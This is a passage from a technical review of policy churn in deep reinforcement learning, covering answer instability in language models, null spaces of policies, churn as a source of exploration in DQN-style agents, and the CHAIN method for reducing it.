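Language models' answers also keep changing late in training. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (2025), in *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, tested successive checkpoints of seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters. Many individual answers kept alternating between right and wrong, and larger models weren't reliably steadier. Over the last fifth of its checkpoints, the 13-billion-parameter model's multiple-choice score had a standard deviation of 2.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for its average score across all tasks. Averaging the weights of neighbouring checkpoints made the scores and the individual answers more stable.

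In *Temporal Sampling for Forgotten Reasoning in LLMs*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied fine-tuning, in which a pretrained model trains further on a narrower task. They saved eight checkpoints per run and counted the questions that at least one checkpoint answered correctly but the final model got wrong. These made up 6.4% to 56.1% of all questions, depending on the model and the benchmark.

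The top of that range is misleading because it comes from a four-option science test on which the final model scored 25.3%, about the same as guessing. If all eight checkpoints guessed independently, about 65% of questions would count as forgotten. The mathematics results are more convincing because lucky guesses are much less likely. On the MATH-500 benchmark, the share of forgotten questions ranged from 6.4% to 29.8%. Averaged over three benchmarks, the share was higher after supervised fine-tuning than after reinforcement learning for all three models tested, so supervised training isn't always more stable.

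A language model's answers also change between releases. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, asked pairs of successive models 2,000 multiple-choice questions, ten times each, and counted a question as changed only if the difference in accuracy was larger than the expected measurement error. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, overall accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points, but 21.3% of questions changed, 11.0% for the better and 10.3% for the worse. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, accuracy rose by 2.8 points and 28.0% of questions changed. The Qwen result is less certain, because randomly reassigning the version labels could produce as many declines as Cacioli observed.

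In the Llama comparison, taking a single answer to each question from each model, with random sampling turned off, missed 42% of the changes found by repeating the questions. A quarter of the flips it did show were too small to count as changes in the repeated test.

The share of correct predictions lost when one model replaces another also depends on which model comes first. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) tested models that judge whether a document is relevant to a search. Replacing Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the judgements Llama 3 had got right, while replacing Llama 3.1 with Llama 3 lost 21.8% of those Llama 3.1 had got right.

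Small margins make switches more likely in a classifier or a Q-network, but they predict changes in long answers less reliably. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether the old model's confidence could predict which of its correct answers would be lost, meaning that the new model would get them wrong. In five updates within the same model family, a lost answer had lower confidence than a retained one in 74% to 84% of comparisons on a multiple-choice benchmark. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, the figure was 44% to 64%, where 50% is chance, though each update there had only 10 to 17 lost answers. Changing any one of a program's many tokens can make it fail, so average confidence over the whole program may hide the small margin at the token that causes the failure.

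## Why performance can hold steady while actions change

An agent can switch between equally good actions without changing its score, whereas a classifier that changes its label for an image must be wrong at least once.

Schaul and colleagues plotted policy change and score together for individual DoubleDQN runs. In Pong, each update still changed the preferred action in about 5% of states when play was near-optimal, though this rate eventually decayed in runs without random exploration (ε = 0).

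They smoothed each curve over 10 million frames, or 625,000 updates, so the curves would not show a policy that played badly for only a few hundred updates. Steady average play therefore doesn't mean every policy along the way played well. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a policy's true performance can oscillate between updates, so it matters which checkpoint one keeps.

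In Freeway, a game about guiding a chicken across a busy road, one of three runs learned to play well and the other two collapsed to a score of zero. The collapsed runs churned much less than the successful one, so low churn does not indicate a good policy.

This is likely because the game gives a reward only for reaching the other side. Once the replay buffer contains no crossings, every reward in it is 0, and the network can match its targets by predicting values near zero everywhere. The temporal-difference errors then almost vanish, and value churn should too.

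### Policies with the same value

Schaul and colleagues define the null space of a policy $\pi$ as the set of policies that have the same value as $\pi$ in every state. They measure its size by its diameter, the largest policy change between any two of its members:

$$|\mathrm{Null}(\pi)| = \max_{\pi',\pi''\in \mathrm{Null}(\pi)} \overline{W}(\pi',\pi'')$$

A null space is large if the choice of action often makes no difference. For instance, a game may ignore the joystick while a character is falling. Or, if the goal is up and to the left, going up first may be just as short as going left first.

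The null space of an optimal policy contains every policy that always picks an optimal action, so its diameter is the share of states with at least two optimal actions. In a 4 × 4 grid with the goal in the top-left corner, only one move starts a shortest route from each of the six other squares in the goal's row and column. In the remaining nine squares, up and left are equally good. If all 15 squares count equally, the diameter is 9/15 = 0.6. An agent could switch between up and left in those nine squares at every update and never take a longer route. A null space of that size could easily accommodate Pong's 5% change per update.

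Atari games seem to have many states in which the choice of action matters little. Nelson (2021), in *Estimates for the Branching Factors of Atari Games*, counted the distinct states reachable from the start of 103 games and estimated how many new states each state leads to on average. The median was 1.19, although the games have between 3 and 18 actions. The figure was 1.06 for Pong, which has six actions, and 1.02 for Freeway, which has three. Some actions do nothing when taken. Q\*bert ignores all input during a jump, and the fire button in Space Invaders has no effect while a shot is in the air. In other cases, different sequences of actions lead to the same state. A Breakout player can move the paddle in many ways before the ball comes down and still hit it in the same place.

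Nelson's figures are per frame, while agents usually hold each action for four frames. Over four frames, Pong's 1.06 compounds to about 1.26, still far below six. A bigger limitation is that the count stopped at a million states. At Pong's growth rate, reaching a million takes about 190 frames, or three seconds of play, and the choice of action may matter more later. The count could also understate the number of ties, because two different states can have the same value.

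Separate training runs can also reach similar scores with different behaviour. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) reports reducing the divergence between runs by up to two orders of magnitude on 18 continuous-control tasks without losing performance. Most of the original divergence was apparently unnecessary for a good score. However, the method makes policies more random where value estimates disagree, and this alone makes any two policies more alike.

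Policies in a null space must have equal values in every state, which is a stricter condition than having equal scores. An evaluation only tests the states that the agent reaches, so two policies can have the same score but very different values in a state that neither visits.

### What a switch costs

Most switches in a real agent are probably between actions of slightly different value, which takes the new policy outside the null space. The performance-difference identity, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, gives the exact cost of replacing an old policy $\pi$ with a new one $\pi'$:

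$$V_{\pi'}(s_0) = V_{\pi}(s_0) + \sum_{s}\frac{d_{\pi'}(s)}{1-\gamma}\,\sum_a A_\pi(s,a)\,\pi'(a|s)$$

Here $A_\pi(s,a)$ is the advantage of an action under the old policy, and $d_{\pi'}$ is the distribution of states that the new policy visits from the starting state $s_0$, with later visits discounted.

The proof in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma* (Sun, 2021) adds up the effects of one action at a time. If the agent takes one action from the new policy and then goes back to the old one, its expected return changes by the advantage of that action. If it takes two before going back, the change is the first advantage plus $\gamma$ times the second. If it never goes back, the change is the discounted sum of all the advantages along the way. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ converts the average advantage per visit into this sum.

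When both policies are greedy, states where the action stays the same contribute nothing, because the old policy's own action has an advantage of 0. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the factor is 100. If the new policy switches in 5% of visited states, and each new action has an advantage of −0.001, the value changes by

$$100 \times 0.05 \times (-0.001) = -0.005$$

If it switches only in one critical state, which accounts for 0.1% of visits, and the new action there has an advantage of −1, the change is

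$$100 \times 0.001 \times (-1) = -0.1$$

This loss is twenty times as large, even though there was only a fiftieth as much churn. Average policy change is therefore a poor guide to how much an update lowers performance unless one also knows the advantages of the new actions.

Small errors in the value estimates can't cause a switch to a much worse action. Errors of up to $e$ can reverse two actions only if their true values differ by at most $2e$, so a switch that lowers the true value by 1 requires an error of at least 0.5. If the agent made the largest possible mistake on every step, it would lose $2e/(1-\gamma)$ in return, or 0.2 when $e = 0.001$ and $\gamma = 0.99$. Kakade and Langford cite a nearly identical bound for errors in state values. A neural network's errors have no guaranteed bound, however, and may be large in a few states.

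A score can also hold steady because good and bad action changes cancel out. This can happen only when the policy is suboptimal, since no action has a positive advantage over an optimal policy. In Pong, where play was nearly optimal, there was little room for improvements to offset mistakes.

The identity assumes that the agent follows the new policy from then on. During training, each of DoubleDQN's greedy policies controls only four decisions before the next one replaces it. A switch to a worse action that soon reverses therefore hurts performance much less during training than it would in a saved policy that stayed in use.

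*Ranking Policy Decisions* gives some idea of how much more some states of a game matter than others. Pouget, Chockler and colleagues (2020) ran trained agents many times, replacing their actions in random sets of states with a repeat of the previous action. They ranked states by how strongly replacing the action there was associated with a low score. They then built simplified policies that used the trained policy only in the top-ranked states and repeated the previous action everywhere else.

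In Pong, the simplified policy reached 90% of the original score when the trained policy chose the action on 42% of steps and the agent repeated its previous action on the rest. With a random ranking of states, the trained policy had to choose on 78% of steps to reach the same score. So the agent can repeat its previous action on more than half of the steps in Pong, provided that the trained policy chooses in the right states. This slightly overstates how well the simple rule works, because the trained policy would often have repeated the previous action anyway.

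In other games, the trained policy had to choose on more steps even with the better ranking, with 93% in Space Invaders and 99% in Atlantis. These figures are partly due to the method, because the simplified policies also used the crude rule in any state that hadn't come up during the ranking. They are still a reason not to assume that Pong is typical.

### Where the late switches happen

If null spaces explain the churn on plateaus, late switches should be concentrated in states where the choice of action doesn't matter. Schaul and colleagues could check this in CATCH because they knew its true Q-values. They tracked a DQN-like agent over 1,000 seeds and separated the states with a true action gap of zero from the rest, which they call critical states.

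Well after the agent had learned to play perfectly, its policy changed mostly in states with no gap in value between actions, typically with the ball still high up. It changed little when the ball was diagonal to the paddle and only one action would get the paddle there in time. The agent's actions in critical states also switched less and less often as training went on.

States with the paddle against a wall showed the opposite trend. When the ball was just above the paddle, the agent rarely switched actions early in training or shortly after convergence, but it switched relatively often much later. Staying still and pushing into the wall have the same effect, and Schaul and colleagues presume that the agent takes a long time to learn this. If they are right, the agent switched more in these states because its value estimates had become more accurate.

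This is good evidence for the null-space account, but churn may be concentrated in tied states partly because the agent trains on them more often. Ties are common in CATCH's starting positions, which the agent trains on especially often. The late rise next to the wall is harder to explain by training frequency, unless the agent also began visiting those states more often.

A state with a zero action gap can still have a bad action. With the ball four rows up and three columns to the right, the paddle can stay or go right and still catch it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, both actions are worth 0.729. Moving left puts the ball out of reach and is worth −0.729. The action gap is zero because the best two actions tie, but switching to the third would lower the value by 1.458. Small errors in the value estimates will often switch the agent between staying and going right, but almost never to going left.

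The evidence from Atari is less clear. R2D2's switches didn't follow the known groups of equivalent joystick actions, which rules out the simplest version of the account, that the agent merely switches between actions that do the same thing. But the null space also includes actions that are equally good only in particular states, such as going up and going down in Pong while the ball is moving away, and these ties can't be identified from the switch counts.

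One could test this explanation on Atari by saving the game at a state where the policy's preferred action has just switched, then playing on many times after each of the two actions, using the same policy. The difference in average return would estimate how much return the switch loses. If most late switches lose almost none, the CATCH result would hold on Atari too.

For now, the Atari evidence is indirect. Agents that learn from stored sequences of several steps must account for the fact that an older policy chose the actions. A cautious algorithm cuts a sequence short where the old and current policies disagree. If they disagree in 10% of states, the first disagreement comes after about ten steps on average, and at 40% it comes after two or three. Schaul and colleagues note that agents often learn surprisingly well from uncut sequences. They suggest that successive greedy policies may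 be approximately in each other's null spaces, in which case the old actions are nearly as good as the new ones. This is plausible, but uncut sequences also spread reward information to earlier steps faster, and that benefit could outweigh real errors caused by the old actions.

### What makes late churn fade

In the critical states of CATCH, the agent's estimates of the actions' values move apart as they approach the true values, so the same amount of noise reverses their order less often. When two actions have the same true value, noise determines which estimate is higher for as long as training continues.

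A simple model shows how this depends on the step size. Let there be one state and two actions, each with random rewards that have a standard deviation of 1. The agent moves both estimates a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a fresh reward at every update. In the long run, the difference between the estimates fluctuates around the true gap with variance $2\alpha/(2-\alpha)$, and its correlation from one update to the next is $1-\alpha$. For normally distributed rewards, this gives:

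| | $\alpha = 0.1$ | $\alpha = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|
| Tied actions: updates that switch the greedy action | 14% | 4.5% |
| True gap of 0.5: share of updates with the wrong action on top | 6% | 0.00003% |

The smaller step size practically eliminates mistakes where there is a clear best action. The tied actions switch less often but never settle.

This agrees with Schaul and colleagues' finding in CATCH that the policy changed less late in training when they cut the learning rate tenfold. In the model, the switches stop completely only when the step size is zero, as it is in IMPALA at the end of training.

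Switching between tied actions doesn't stop even if the step size shrinks towards zero. Suppose each estimate in the model is the average of all rewards so far, which corresponds to a step size of $1/n$ at update $n$. The switching rate falls towards zero, but the total number of switches keeps growing, reaching about 640 after a million updates. With a constant step size of 0.1, the total would be about 144,000.

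Full tabular Q-learning behaves much like the model when the step size is constant. Zhang and Xie (2024), in *Constant Stepsize Q-learning*, proved that the values converge to a probability distribution instead of to fixed numbers if the step size is small enough and a fixed policy gathers the data. Their upper bound on the distribution's variance shrinks with the step size. *A Distributional Analysis of Sampling-Based Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) proves that a version that updates every table entry at once converges to a distribution for any constant step size up to 1.

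No such theorem covers DoubleDQN, but the weights of neural networks also keep changing after performance has levelled off. In *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021) resumed the training of five image classifiers that had already converged. Over ten more passes through the data, the weights kept changing at a nearly constant speed and moved further and further from where they had started. The paper traces this motion to the learning rate, the noise from random batches and the shape of the loss. DoubleDQN also has a fixed learning rate and small random batches, so there is no reason to expect its Q-values to stop changing.

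A constant step size doesn't guarantee continued churn, though, because the noise can fade. This may be what happened in the Pong runs with ε = 0. The only randomness in the game was the number of idle steps at the start, from 0 to 30, so a fixed greedy policy could play at most 31 different games. As the policy changes less, the replay buffer fills with copies of the same few games, the network fits them more closely, and the updates shrink. With ε = 0.01, the agent acts randomly in about one of every hundred decisions, and each random action can lead to positions that the network has rarely seen.

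## Churn as a source of exploration

An Atari agent with a fixed policy and no random actions (ε = 0) would keep repeating the same few playthroughs. If the policy keeps changing, the agent sometimes takes an action that the previous policy would not have taken and reaches a screen it has rarely seen. Schaul and colleagues therefore argue that churn is a significant source of exploration in DQN-style agents. They point out that reducing churn can lower the score, and that an agent with churn often doesn't need random actions.

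The paper's wording became more cautious over time. The abstract on the conference's web page calls churn a "beneficial" form of exploration, but the published abstract calls it "potentially beneficial". An earlier version also states that acting with less churn reduces performance, while the published version states that it "sometimes reduces" performance.

### How churn differs from random actions

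With ε = 0.01 and six available actions, an agent departs from its greedy action on about 0.8% of decisions. DoubleDQN updates every four decisions, and each update changes the greedy action in about 9% of states, or about 2.3% per decision. If the states the agent visits are typical of the replay buffer, churn changes its greedy action nearly three times as often as a random action replaces it.

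Random actions also don't last. The ICLR blog post *Behavioral Differences in Mode-Switching Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* gives ε-greedy as the primary example of exploration that lasts one step at a time. The next greedy action often undoes the random one. Suppose a reward lies ten steps to the left and the greedy policy goes right. With four actions and ε = 0.01, the chance of ten random moves to the left in a row is about $0.0025^{10}$, or $10^{-26}$.

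Churn can get the agent there much more easily. The ten screens along the way look alike, so an update that raises the value of "left" in one will probably raise it in the others. If left becomes the greedy action in all ten, the agent walks straight to the reward, provided the switch lasts through the two or three updates that happen on the way. Many switches reverse quickly. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to produce this kind of consistent behaviour, but they infer it from how the policies change and don't measure how long the detours last.

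Churn also favours actions that the agent already rates nearly as highly as the best one, because small changes in value can only reverse small gaps. This helps in games where one wrong move is fatal, since an agent that usually dies early can't learn much about the later parts of the game. When Clark and colleagues tested their trained BTR agent on Phoenix, it scored 330,000 with no random actions, 194,000 when 1% of its actions were random and 94,000 when 3% were.

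The same preference is a weakness if the agent badly underrates a good action. Churn may never make that action the agent's highest-ranked choice, whereas ε-greedy exploration eventually tries every action.

### Comparison with Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, also explores by acting greedily on values that change. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action. It samples one set of values from this distribution and takes the action with the highest sampled value. In a task with many steps, it can keep the same sample for a whole episode and so follow an unusual plan to the end.

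Thompson sampling's exploration is calibrated in the sense that the agent tries each action about as often as that action is likely to be the best, given the data so far. Suppose one slot machine has paid out on 500 of 1,000 plays and another on 4 of 10. The second machine has the lower average, but ten plays are too few to estimate its payout rate well, so Thompson sampling still chooses it about a quarter of the time. If the second machine had instead paid out on 400 of 1,000 plays, Thompson sampling would choose it only a few times in a million.

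Churn isn't calibrated to how much the agent knows. In the two-action model from the previous section, the step size determined how often tied actions switched, regardless of how many rewards the agent had seen. In CATCH, late switches happened mostly in states where the best actions tie, so the agent learns almost nothing from trying a different one. BTR's churn on Phoenix ranged from 0.5% to 11% depending on its components, but the agents' knowledge of the game probably didn't differ twentyfold.

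Churn may still be loosely connected to uncertainty. The values of rarely tried actions depend mostly on side effects of other updates, so they may drift more than well-tested values and occasionally become the highest. But nothing ensures that they drift upwards or by the right amount.

*Langevin DQN* (2020) shows that noise in the updates can be enough for an agent to explore well. The algorithm differs from DQN only in adding Gaussian noise to each change in the network's weights, and it achieved "deep" exploration, which means following a long series of steps to reach something informative. Its designers chose that noise for exploration, whereas the noise behind churn comes from batch sizes, learning rates and training targets that people chose for other reasons. Schaul and colleagues therefore say that consistent behaviour is necessary for deep exploration but perhaps not sufficient.

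### Four versions of DoubleDQN

To test whether churn helps exploration, Schaul and colleagues trained DoubleDQN on 15 Atari games with and without random actions, and with either the online or the target network choosing the greedy actions. The target network changes only once every 120,000 frames, about half an hour of play, so acting with it removes most of the churn from the agent's behaviour while the online network still trains as usual.

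| | Online network acts | Target network acts |
|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.01 | Standard agent | Sometimes scores lower |
| ε = 0 | Performs well in many games | Collapses in most games |

Each version had three seeds per game, which is too few to detect small differences but enough to notice a collapse. The results suggest that churn and random actions can partly replace each other. Removing one often does little harm, but removing both usually does a lot. The relative importance of the two varies by game.

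The collapse makes sense because a fixed greedy policy can play at most 31 different games, one for each possible number of idle steps at the start. The replay buffer covers about 33 refreshes of the target network, so with ε = 0 it holds at most about a thousand different games, many of which may be nearly identical.

Acting with the target network also delays the agent's use of what it has just learned. Schaul and colleagues argue that this delay should hardly matter, because correcting for it would shift the learning curve left by only 120,000 frames, or 0.06% of a run.

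This reply deals only with a lag in the score, but a delay could also slow learning itself. If the online network overrates an action, an agent that acts with it will soon try the action and correct the estimate, while an agent that acts with the target network may not try it for thousands of updates. The table offers a better defence, because both versions in the right-hand column have the same delay, yet the one with random actions usually avoids collapse, so delay alone can't be the cause.

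What the agent gains from churn is less clear. It might discover better ways to play, or it might only keep testing and correcting its own mistakes. Ostrovski and colleagues' passive learners collapsed without such corrections. Both benefits come from more varied data, and the scores in the four-way experiment don't distinguish between them.

### Half of the random actions remained

The "ε = 0" versions of DoubleDQN took random actions only during the first 2% of training, while ε decayed from 1 on the usual schedule.

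That short phase covers one million decisions, and if ε falls linearly, about 500,000 of them are random. The standard agent makes another 49 million decisions at ε = 0.01, which adds about 490,000 random ones. So the version with ε = 0 still took about half as many random actions as the standard agent, all of them at the start.

These early actions can't have supplied varied data throughout training. The buffer holds the last million decisions, so the data from the random phase were gone after about 4% of the run, and the agent learned only from greedy play after that. But the random phase may have given the agent a good enough start for churn to provide sufficient exploration afterwards. The experiment therefore supports the claim that churn can sustain exploration after a random start, but provides little evidence about whether churn could replace that start. Training DoubleDQN with ε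 = 0 from the first frame would test this directly.

### How much churn exploration needs

Schaul and colleagues next varied how quickly the acting policy changed. They added a third copy of the network, the acting network, which chose all actions greedily and copied the online network's weights at regular intervals. The target network kept its usual update schedule, so the experiment didn't change how often the training targets shifted.

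Refreshing the acting network at least once every 1,000 updates or so preserved most of the benefit, although more frequent refreshes helped further in some games. With a refresh every 1,000 updates, the agent plays with one fixed policy for about four and a half minutes of game time and uses about 12,500 different policies in a run instead of 12.5 million.

The reduction in policy change is a little smaller than that, because policies 1,000 updates apart differ more than policies one update apart. R2D2's usual range after 100 updates is centred on a difference in 40% of states. If DoubleDQN's successive acting policies differ by the same amount, its behaviour switches about 5,000 times per state in total, compared with about 1.1 million times in the standard agent. So more than 99% of the switches seem to add little to exploration.

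Holding the policy fixed for 4,000 decisions did no serious damage, which suggests that the agent doesn't need to act on every small change immediately. A moderately varied series of policies seems to be enough.

Evidence from Advantage Learning, which widens action gaps and reduces churn, supports the same conclusion. In Schaul and colleagues' tests on five games with ε = 0, it trained successfully and outperformed double Q-learning. This is weaker evidence than the acting-network experiment, because Advantage Learning also changes the values the agent learns, which could raise its score even if it explored less well. But it shows that an agent without random actions can train successfully with substantially less churn than DoubleDQN has.

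### Agents that still need random actions

Churn alone is not always enough for exploration. R2D2's churn per update is about two-thirds of DoubleDQN's, yet when Schaul and colleagues set ε to 0 in R2D2, exploration appeared to suffer in about half of the 15 games.

They suggest two main reasons: R2D2 had no initial phase of random actions, and it goes through far fewer policies because it makes only 40,000 updates in a run. Each copy of the game uses even fewer policies. R2D2 plays on 192 copies, and each copy fetches new weights every 400 decisions, so each uses only about 650 sets of weights during the run. DoubleDQN used about 1,700 when it acted with the target network, and in that setup it collapsed in most games without random actions. The R2D2 copies may fetch their weights at different times, in which case they would use more policies in total.

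Parallel play also adds limited variety. If all 192 copies started a game with the same weights and kept them to the end, they could play at most 31 different games. Schaul and colleagues suspect that R2D2 relies more than DQN on random actions to diversify its replay data.

The two agents differ in too many ways to tell from these runs which explanation matters more. Adding the random start to R2D2 would be a simple first test. Either way, the rate of churn per update is a poor guide to how well an agent explores. The variety of policies that generate its data is probably more important.

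The BTR agent uses noisy networks, which vary its behaviour by adding learned random perturbations to the weights. Schaul and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding ε-greedy exploration to noisy networks gave no significant advantage, but Clark and colleagues found that the effect depends on the game. Without ε-greedy exploration, BTR did better on BattleZone and Phoenix, which demand precise control, but it scored only 0 on Double Dunk, where the final version scored 23. The final version uses both methods for the first half of training and noisy networks alone for the second.

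Noisy networks and whatever churn the agent had did not together provide enough exploration on Double Dunk. Clark and colleagues didn't report churn on that game, but on Phoenix their full agent, BTR, had a churn rate of 3.8%. They suggest that this level "potentially provides some exploratory benefits", but they didn't test this. The full agent scored 330,000 on Phoenix. Without implicit quantile networks, churn was 0.5% and the score was about 187,000. Without Munchausen learning, churn was 11.0% and the score was about 184,000. Removing either component also changes what the network learns, which is a more likely reason for the lower scores than moderate churn working best.

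### Smaller batches and noisier updates

If noisy updates help an agent explore, making them noisier should help most when the agent takes no random actions. Obando-Ceron, Bellemare and Castro (2023) ran a test close to this in *Small batch deep reinforcement learning*. They trained QR-DQN, a variant of DQN that learns the distribution of future reward, with different batch sizes, where smaller batches give noisier updates. On four Atari games known to be hard to explore, agents with a final ε of 0 tended to score higher with smaller batches. These agents still took random actions early in training, because ε started at 1, as in the DoubleDQN experiments, and decayed over the first million frames.

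The result fits the exploration hypothesis, but smaller batches also helped with ordinary ε-greedy exploration. Across 60 games, cutting the batch size from 32 to 8 improved QR-DQN's performance by 98% on average, with significant gains in 38 games. The gain at ε = 0 could therefore have the same unknown cause as the gain with ε-greedy exploration.

Obando-Ceron and colleagues also found that smaller batches didn't help the original DQN, whose training target includes the reward from only one step, but did help when the target included rewards from several steps. If smaller batches helped mainly by increasing exploration, it isn't obvious why the benefit would depend on the form of the target. Noisier updates may also harm learning, and in one-step agents such as DQN this harm may outweigh the benefit.

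In a more direct test of noise, the researchers kept the batch size at 32 and added Gaussian noise to the training targets. This also improved scores, though not equally in all games. Again, better exploration is only one possible explanation, and the paper doesn't report how often the greedy action changed. A stronger test would add the noise to a network that chooses actions but not to the one that learns.

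In 2024, Tang and Berseth still described the effect of churn on exploration as poorly understood. Their method reduced churn in DoubleDQN and raised its scores on MinAtar, which is evidence that agents don't need all their churn. But the method changes learning as well as behaviour, so the result doesn't isolate churn's effect on exploration. None of these later studies repeated the four-way comparison.

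### Did researchers select for churn?

Schaul and colleagues doubt that a useful exploration mechanism would emerge entirely by chance, and conjecture that researchers unknowingly selected for it. Researchers try many network architectures, learning rates and batch sizes, and keep the combinations that score well. If churn helps exploration, combinations with too little churn would tend to explore badly and be dropped, while those with too much would be unstable. Over the years, this could have pushed the standard settings towards a useful amount of churn.

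The paper states that there is no evidence for this. Most of the practitioners surveyed greatly underestimated the rate of policy change, which fits the "without knowing" part but doesn't show that any selection took place.

The acting-network experiment makes a strong version of the conjecture doubtful. If over 99% of the switches are unnecessary for exploration, selection for exploration can't explain why there are so many. At most, it could have kept churn from falling very low. A simpler explanation, which the paper touches on, is that people often choose the largest learning rate that keeps training stable, because it makes learning fast. The resulting large steps would produce a lot of churn even if churn had no use.

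One way to test the conjecture would be to tune two sets of agents, one that gathers its own data and one that learns from varied data supplied by another exploration method. If tuning favors churn because it helps exploration, the first set should end up with settings that cause more churn.

Even if the history is wrong, a weaker version of the idea has practical consequences. A method that makes learning more stable might also reduce churn. In an agent with little other exploration, this could make the data less varied and lower the score, leading researchers to reject a good method for the wrong reason. Schaul and colleagues suggest revisiting such methods. They would also like a separate, adjustable mechanism that produces the same consistent exploration, so that researchers could tune learning and exploration independently. The acting network is a crude example, since its refresh interval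 controls how often behaviour changes without altering the learning rule.

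## How churn disturbs later learning, and methods that reduce it

An agent uses its Q-network's estimates both to choose actions and to compute the targets for later training. Churn that varies the agent's experience can therefore also corrupt what the agent learns from that experience.

### The chain effect

Tang and Berseth describe a cycle that they call the chain effect of churn:

1. A training step changes values in states outside the batch. If the agent has a separate actor, its actions there change too.
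2. These changes affect each other. New values change which action looks best, or the direction in which an actor should adjust its action. A new action changes the value of following the policy in that state.
3. The next training step uses the altered values and actions, so it differs from the step the agent would have taken without churn. It also causes more churn, and the cycle repeats.

In the linear agent from earlier, training on state A raised the value of left in state B from 0.50 to 0.60, above the 0.55 for right, although B was not in the batch. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and the next batch contains a transition into B with no reward. Before the churn, the target for this transition was $0.9 \times 0.55 = 0.495$. In Double DQN, the online network now chooses left in B, but left is still worth 0.50 in the target network, so the target drops to 0.45. When the agent refreshes the target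 network, the target rises to 0.54. The agent has learned nothing new about B, but each change in the target alters the value of the state before B and, through the shared weights, the values of other states.

Tang and Berseth derive the difference between an update with churn and one without it for actor-critic agents. This difference comes from changes in the value estimates, in the actions that the training targets assume, and in the gradients of the networks. They call it a bias, but its sign can vary between updates, so some of it may cancel out. They argue that churn and bias can amplify each other, but leave a theoretical analysis under concrete assumptions to future work. In the actor-critic agents TD3 and SAC, the difference between the current networks and older copies grew at first and then levelled off. They suspect that the target network limits this difference.

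Some policy churn may be useful. In TD3 and SAC, the new actions in states outside the batch had higher estimated values on average than the old ones. Training on some states seems to have improved the policy in others, which is the purpose of sharing weights. But these estimates come from a critic whose outputs also churn, so the improvement may not be real.

### Consequences for different agents

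When a value-based agent's greedy action changes, so do its behaviour, the data it later collects and, in Double DQN, its training targets. Tang and Berseth "suspect" that this hinders learning, and they test the idea by reducing churn.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) trains action probabilities directly and is designed to limit how much they change at once. It collects experience with a fixed policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$, then trains on it in mini-batches. For each stored action it computes the ratio $\pi(a|s)/\pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)$. If training has already moved this ratio in the desired direction beyond the range from $1-c$ to $1+c$, the objective becomes flat for that action and provides no gradient to move the ratio further.

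This limit applies only to transitions in the current mini-batch. Suppose $c = 0.1$ and the action in some transition starts with a probability of 0.200. Training on that transition raises the probability to 0.216, a ratio of 1.08, which is within the limit. A later mini-batch without the transition then raises the probability by another 5% as a side effect, to about 0.227. The ratio is now 1.13, above the limit of 1.1. When the transition comes up again, the objective is flat, so it neither pushes the ratio further nor brings it back.

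A PPO update can change action probabilities for transitions outside its mini-batch, and the objective does not limit those changes. In Tang and Berseth's robot-control experiments, PPO collected 2,048 steps of experience, split them into 32 mini-batches and went through them ten times, making 320 updates. Each transition was in the mini-batch for only ten of these updates, so the other 310 could change its action's probability unchecked.

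In actor-critic agents such as TD3, both the actor and the critic churn. The value of the policy in a state is $Q(s,\pi(s))$, which changes if either the critic's estimate or the actor's action changes. The critic uses this value in its targets, and the actor trains to increase it, so churn in either network can misdirect the training of both.

### CHAIN: penalising changes outside the batch

To reduce churn, Tang and Berseth add a penalty to the training loss. They call the method CHAIN, for Churn Approximated Reduction. At each update, the agent draws a training batch $B_{\text{train}}$ and a separate reference batch $B_{\text{ref}}$. It then measures how much the network's outputs on the reference batch have changed since the previous version of the network:

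$$L_{\text{QC}}(\theta_t) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim B_{\text{ref}}}\Big[\big(Q(s,a;\theta_t)-Q(s,a;\theta_{t-1})\big)^2\Big]$$

The agent minimises the usual loss plus the weighted penalty:

$$L(\theta_t, B_{\text{train}}) + \lambda_Q\, L_{\text{QC}}(\theta_t, B_{\text{ref}})$$

A similar term penalises changes in an actor's policy. It uses the squared distance between the old and new actions if the policy is deterministic, or the KL divergence (a measure of difference between probability distributions) if it is stochastic.

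CHAIN penalises churn from the previous update, because churn from the coming update can't be measured until that update has been made. In the example above, if B is in the reference batch, the penalty pulls the value of *left* from 0.60 back towards 0.50. It does this even if 0.60 is closer to the truth, so it can also slow useful generalisation. The comparison copy moves forward one step with each update, so the penalty resists fast changes but allows slow movement in a consistent direction.

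The weight $\lambda_Q$ needs tuning because the usual loss and the penalty can differ greatly in size. Tang and Berseth set it to 50 for the MinAtar version of Breakout and 100 for the other MinAtar games. They also offer an automatic version:

$$\lambda_Q = \beta\,\frac{|\bar L_Q|}{|\bar L_{\text{QC}}|}$$

The bars denote running averages. If the usual loss averages 0.02, the penalty averages 0.00001 and $\beta = 0.05$, then $\lambda_Q = 100$, and the weighted penalty is 5% of the usual loss. $\lambda_Q$ adjusts as the losses change, but someone still has to choose $\beta$. Tang and Berseth used 0.05 for DoubleDQN on MinAtar, 0.02 or 0.1 for PPO depending on the task, and 0.00005 for TD3. They acknowledge that no single setting works everywhere.

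### Results with CHAIN

On MinAtar, CHAIN reduced value churn and greedy-action changes in DoubleDQN. Scores across six seeds also improved, most clearly on Asterix and Seaquest. Setting CHAIN's weight automatically worked at least as well as setting it manually.

Tang and Berseth tested CHAIN with PPO on simulated robots, using twelve seeds, and found higher scores on most tasks. In a closer comparison of four tasks, CHAIN helped on Ant and HalfCheetah but made little difference on Hopper and Walker2d. For TD3 and SAC, the policy penalty often helped, especially on Ant, while the value penalty helped only slightly. When both penalties were used, their benefits did not readily add up.

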